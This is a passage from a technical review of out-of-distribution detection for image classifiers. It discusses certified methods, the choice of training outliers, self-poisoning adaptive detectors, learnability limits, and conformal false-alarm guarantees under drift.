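Images of entirely new objects are further away. A photograph of an animal that is in no dataset will practically never lie within 0.01 of a certified image. Whether the classifier is unsure about it depends on how well the training generalized, as with outlier exposure, which has no certificates. Stoica and colleagues leave real-world corruptions, changes of content and images from generative models to future work on their own detector, so their robustness tests don't cover these cases either.

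### Tiny Images and its replacements

Because generalization matters so much, the choice of training outliers does too. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that for general image classification, the outliers should include essentially any image that might turn up in use. To approximate this, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that Torralba, Fergus and Freeman published in 2008 with images for a very long list of English nouns. GOOD's training makes 900 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and uses about 45 million outliers, so a typical outlier appears only once.

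In 2020, the creators withdrew the collection after Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu pointed out offensive labels in it. The detectors never used the labels, but researchers who wanted to avoid the collection needed other images. Meinke and colleagues switched to OpenImages for the CIFAR tasks and moved their results with tiny images to an appendix for comparison with earlier work. For Restricted ImageNet, they used the ImageNet photographs that show none of its nine kinds of animal. The cleaned set of 300,000 images that Rashid and colleagues used is a subset of the withdrawn collection.

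The change affected the results. Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD80 with its original code and the new outliers, which gives a fairly direct comparison:

| GOOD80 for CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | Tiny images | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 87.4% |
| AUC on CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 76.7% |
| Guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-100 | 42.3% | 47.1% |
| AUC on house numbers | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| Guaranteed AUC on house numbers | 38.0% | 43.4% |
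| Guaranteed AUC on classrooms | 55.2% | 70.6% |

With OpenImages, the guarantees improved while accuracy and the ordinary AUCs in the table fell. Some of this may be variation between training runs, since there is only one run of each kind. But the 15-point difference on classrooms is larger than many differences between methods, so guaranteed AUCs are hard to compare across papers that use different outliers.

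The earlier papers may have reported overly favourable results on near-OOD images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of the tiny images dataset, which also supplied the training outliers. Even with the exact CIFAR images removed from the outliers, the CIFAR-100 images used to test a CIFAR-10 classifier were new but came from the same source as the outliers it was trained on.

The size of the improvement from outlier exposure fits this suspicion. In three papers that used tiny images as outliers, it raised the AUC of CIFAR-10 classifiers on CIFAR-100 by between 5.4 and 8.1 points. With OpenImages, it raised the AUC by only 1.1 points, from 90.0% to 91.1%, though the ordinary classifier was already better in that case and had less room to improve. Meinke and colleagues also observe that all methods perform poorly at separating the two CIFAR sets when OpenImages provides the outliers.

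Restricted ImageNet has a milder form of the same problem. The rest of ImageNet includes airliners and several kinds of car, and two of the OOD test sets show aircraft and cars. ProoD's guaranteed AUC was 67.4% on aircraft and 65.7% on cars, compared with 57.5% on flowers. Some of the difference is probably because the familiar photographs include insects on flowers, but ImageNet also has few classes of flower.

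### Collecting outliers during use

An operator could try to avoid this dependence by collecting novel inputs as they arrive. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) studies detectors that do this. They keep a bank of inputs that looked unfamiliar and score each new input partly by its similarity to the bank. They add a fixed share of every batch to the bank, choosing the inputs that look most unfamiliar.

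The detector adds inputs to the bank even when a batch contains nothing novel, so it adds unusual familiar ones. Similar familiar inputs then look unfamiliar too, and the detector adds them as well. Balachandran found that when a share ρ of the bank consists of such mistakes, they make up about 0.05 + 0.945ρ of new entries. The share of mistakes in the bank settles where these two values are equal, at 0.05/0.055, or about 91%.

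This happened in practice when at most 10% of the inputs were novel and the novel ones arrived in bursts. Familiar inputs then made up more than 90% of the bank, and the AUC averaged 16.3 points lower than that of the same detector without updates. In a repeat with new random seeds, it was 11.4 points lower.

The proposed remedy is a gate that compares each candidate with a fixed set of familiar inputs instead of the bank. In the main experiments, this kept the share of mistakes at or below 11.1%, but detection was no better than with no bank. Balachandran acknowledges this and presents the gate as a safety measure. The experiments only covered banks on top of fixed features, so retraining a network on checked novelties might still help.

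### What theory allows for unknown novelties

A general guarantee would have to cover distributions of novel inputs that nobody has sampled. Salehi and colleagues call modelling all possible unknown distributions intractable. According to Balachandran's summary, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that OOD detection is not learnable without restrictions on the distribution of novel inputs. "Learnable" roughly means that, with enough familiar data, some training procedure would come close to the best possible detector whatever the novel inputs were.

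The difficulty arises partly because novel inputs can overlap with the training classes. Suppose a classifier is trained on dogs but not wolves, and some photographs of wolves are indistinguishable from photographs of dogs. The best decision on such a photograph depends on how often wolves turn up, which can't be learned from a training set of dogs. Even without overlap, a detector has to generalize beyond its training images, so it accepts some inputs it has never seen. Someone could then define a distribution consisting only of novel inputs that the detector accepts.

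None of this contradicts the certificates, which concern a fixed network and a fixed ball, but extending their results to new kinds of input requires an assumption. When training on outliers, the assumption is that future new inputs will resemble those outliers in whatever respects the network has learned.

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) instead assumes an upper limit on the share of novel inputs. Its method combines a sample of familiar inputs with an unlabelled sample that contains some novel ones. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the guarantee holds up to a small error with high probability.

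Let π be the novel share, F the share of familiar inputs that a threshold flags, N the share of novel inputs that it flags, and M the share of the mixed sample that it flags. Then M = (1 − π)F + πN, so

N = (M − (1 − π)F) / π.

Suppose π is 10% and a threshold flags 5% of the familiar sample and 11% of the mixed one. Then it flags (0.11 − 0.045)/0.1, or 65%, of the novelties, an estimate that requires no labelled novelties. If π were actually 20%, the threshold would flag only 35% of them. Overestimating π is therefore safer than underestimating it, because it makes the estimate of N too low rather than too high. When π is small, the estimate is unreliable because sampling errors are also divided by π. At π = 1%, an error of half a percentage point in M changes the estimate of N by 50 points.

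This kind of guarantee limits missed novelties, which operators usually want, but it applies only while novelties come from the same mixture. If the score separates familiar from novel inputs poorly, a threshold that catches enough novelties may also flag a large share of familiar inputs.

### Conformal tests and false alarms

Conformal tests need no assumption about novel inputs, because they limit only false alarms. Suppose an operator has scored 999 held-out familiar photographs, with higher scores for less familiar ones. A new photograph triggers an alarm if at most 49 of the 999 score at least as high. If the new photograph is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

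The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. If the score were a random number, the test would flag 5% of familiar photographs and miss 95% of the novel ones.

The guarantee also fails if the familiar inputs change. Balachandran calibrated detectors on training data for a false-alarm rate of 10% and tested them in 96 settings with image, text and document data. The actual rate averaged 19.4%. The familiar test data differed from the training data in how widely the features varied, which was enough to raise the rate. A change of weather or camera could have a similar effect.

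His remedy sets the threshold using the unlabeled incoming stream. Suppose at most 20% of the stream is novel and the operator accepts false alarms on 10% of familiar inputs. The method flags the 8% of the stream with the highest scores, or slightly fewer to allow for sampling error. At least 80% of the stream is familiar, so even if every flagged input were familiar, the false-alarm rate would be at most 8/80, which is 10%.

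The 20% can come from a policy decision, in which case the guarantee holds as long as the true share stays below it. The method can also estimate the share from the stream, but the estimate is reliable only if the drift in the familiar data outweighs the number of novel inputs that look ordinary. Nobody can check that condition without labels.

Balachandran tested the version with the estimate in 1,695 experiments in which drift had clearly raised the false-alarm rate and at most 10% of the inputs were novel. The false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. The method caught a median of 67% as many novel inputs as a threshold set with labelled data. The experiments left out settings in which the basic detector had an AUC above 99.5% or below 62%, so they don't cover the hardest near-OOD tasks. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, with code promised on acceptance.

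Some of the lost detection is unavoidable. The preprint proves this by comparing two situations, each with 1,000 inputs:

| | Familiar inputs | Familiar inputs with high scores | Novel inputs, all with high scores | High scores in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data have drifted | 1,000 | 145 | 0 | 145 |
| Novelties have arrived | 950 | 95 | 50 | 145 |

The novelties in the second situation have the same scores as the most unusual tenth of the original familiar data, so without labels the two streams look identical and any method must treat them the same way. To keep false alarms at 10% in the first situation, a method can flag at most 100 of the 145 high scores. In the second, it then catches at most 100/145, or 69%, of the novelties. In general, the largest share of novelties it can catch is α/(π + α(1 − π)), where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and π is the share of inputs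 that are novel.

Methods can exceed the ceiling on most novel inputs in the benchmarks, which are easier to recognize than novel inputs that resemble unusual familiar ones. But near-OOD data can fairly be described as resembling unusual familiar inputs. Balachandran also simulated an attacker who made novel inputs imitate the unusual familiar ones. The false-alarm rate did not change, but detection fell towards the level expected if the two kinds of input were indistinguishable.

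### Near images, larger models and use in 2025 and 2026

Near OOD images remain difficult even when nobody alters them. Stoica and colleagues tested their smoothed detector on a network with all 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| OOD images | Group | AUC | Share accepted at the 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| NINCO | near | 82.8% | 51.7% |
| Textures | far | 86.9% | 48.5% |
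| OpenImage-O | far | 88.4% | 36.5% |
| iNaturalist | far | 91.3% | 29.6% |

These results come from one detector that gives up some ordinary performance for robustness, so they do not show the best possible in 2026. But De la Jara and colleagues, who aimed only at ordinary performance, also found no gain on the hardest near sets for ImageNet.

A detector's guaranteed AUC can't exceed its ordinary AUC, because an attack can only raise the confidence of OOD images. If a detector has an ordinary AUC of 71.7% on SSB-hard, even a perfect certificate can't guarantee more than 71.7%.

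The detector in the table has no certificate. Meinke and colleagues described their results on Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class task, as the first worst-case OOD guarantees on high-resolution images to their knowledge. The formula would also work for 1,000 classes, bounding the confidence at 0.999 w_max + 0.001, where w_max is the small detector's certified maximum. Finding training outliers is a bigger obstacle, because the rest of ImageNet can't supply them once all its classes are familiar. ProoD's guarantees are also much weaker for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which is discouraging for tasks with many classes.

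The same formula would hold if CLIP, which compares images with text, supplied the class probabilities. But CLIP users can write a new list of classes at any time, and ProoD's detector has to be trained to recognize which images are familiar for a given list. Each new list could require new outliers and another round of certified training.

The ball does not apply to language models, because a pixel value can change by 0.01 but a word can only be replaced by another word. A certificate for text would need a definition of which replacements count as small, and a different calculation. The false-alarm guarantee is easier to apply to language models because it uses only scores. Balachandran tested it on features from CLIP and from RoBERTa, a language model, but as with images, the guarantee does not bound confidence.

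In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues wrote that certified methods had not yet had much practical impact because a significant loss in accuracy is usually unacceptable. ProoD largely removed that loss, but its published tests are on benchmark images. The papers from 2026 are no closer to deployment. Stoica and colleagues cite autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis as motivation but test on CIFAR and ImageNet. Balachandran lists fraud detection, network intrusion and clinical monitoring as suitable applications but says he has not tested them.

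### The case for certifying small changes anyway

Defenders of certificates can accept most of these limits. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that empirical checks are not enough to trust deep learning with high-stakes decisions. ACET and ATOM support this argument, since both passed their original tests but largely failed against better attacks. On Restricted ImageNet, ProoD matched outlier exposure at separating unaltered flowers from animals, with no loss of accuracy. When an attack altered the flowers, only ProoD stayed above chance, and its proof guarantees that result. The proof removes part of one failure mode with little loss of performance, and other methods can deal with fog or new objects.

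Kwiatkowska and Zhang take a similar view of certification in general. They recommend reserving it for safety- or security-critical settings because it is resource-intensive, and they treat it as one technique within a wider process that also needs regulation and clear accountability.

How much this failure mode matters depends on whether an attacker has to keep the changes small. If a person also looks at the images, visible noise would raise suspicion but a change of two brightness levels would not, so the ball describes the attacker's options fairly well. If nobody looks, the attacker has no reason to stay in the ball and can submit different photographs, or patterns like the ones Nguyen and colleagues evolved, until the classifier is confident about one of them.
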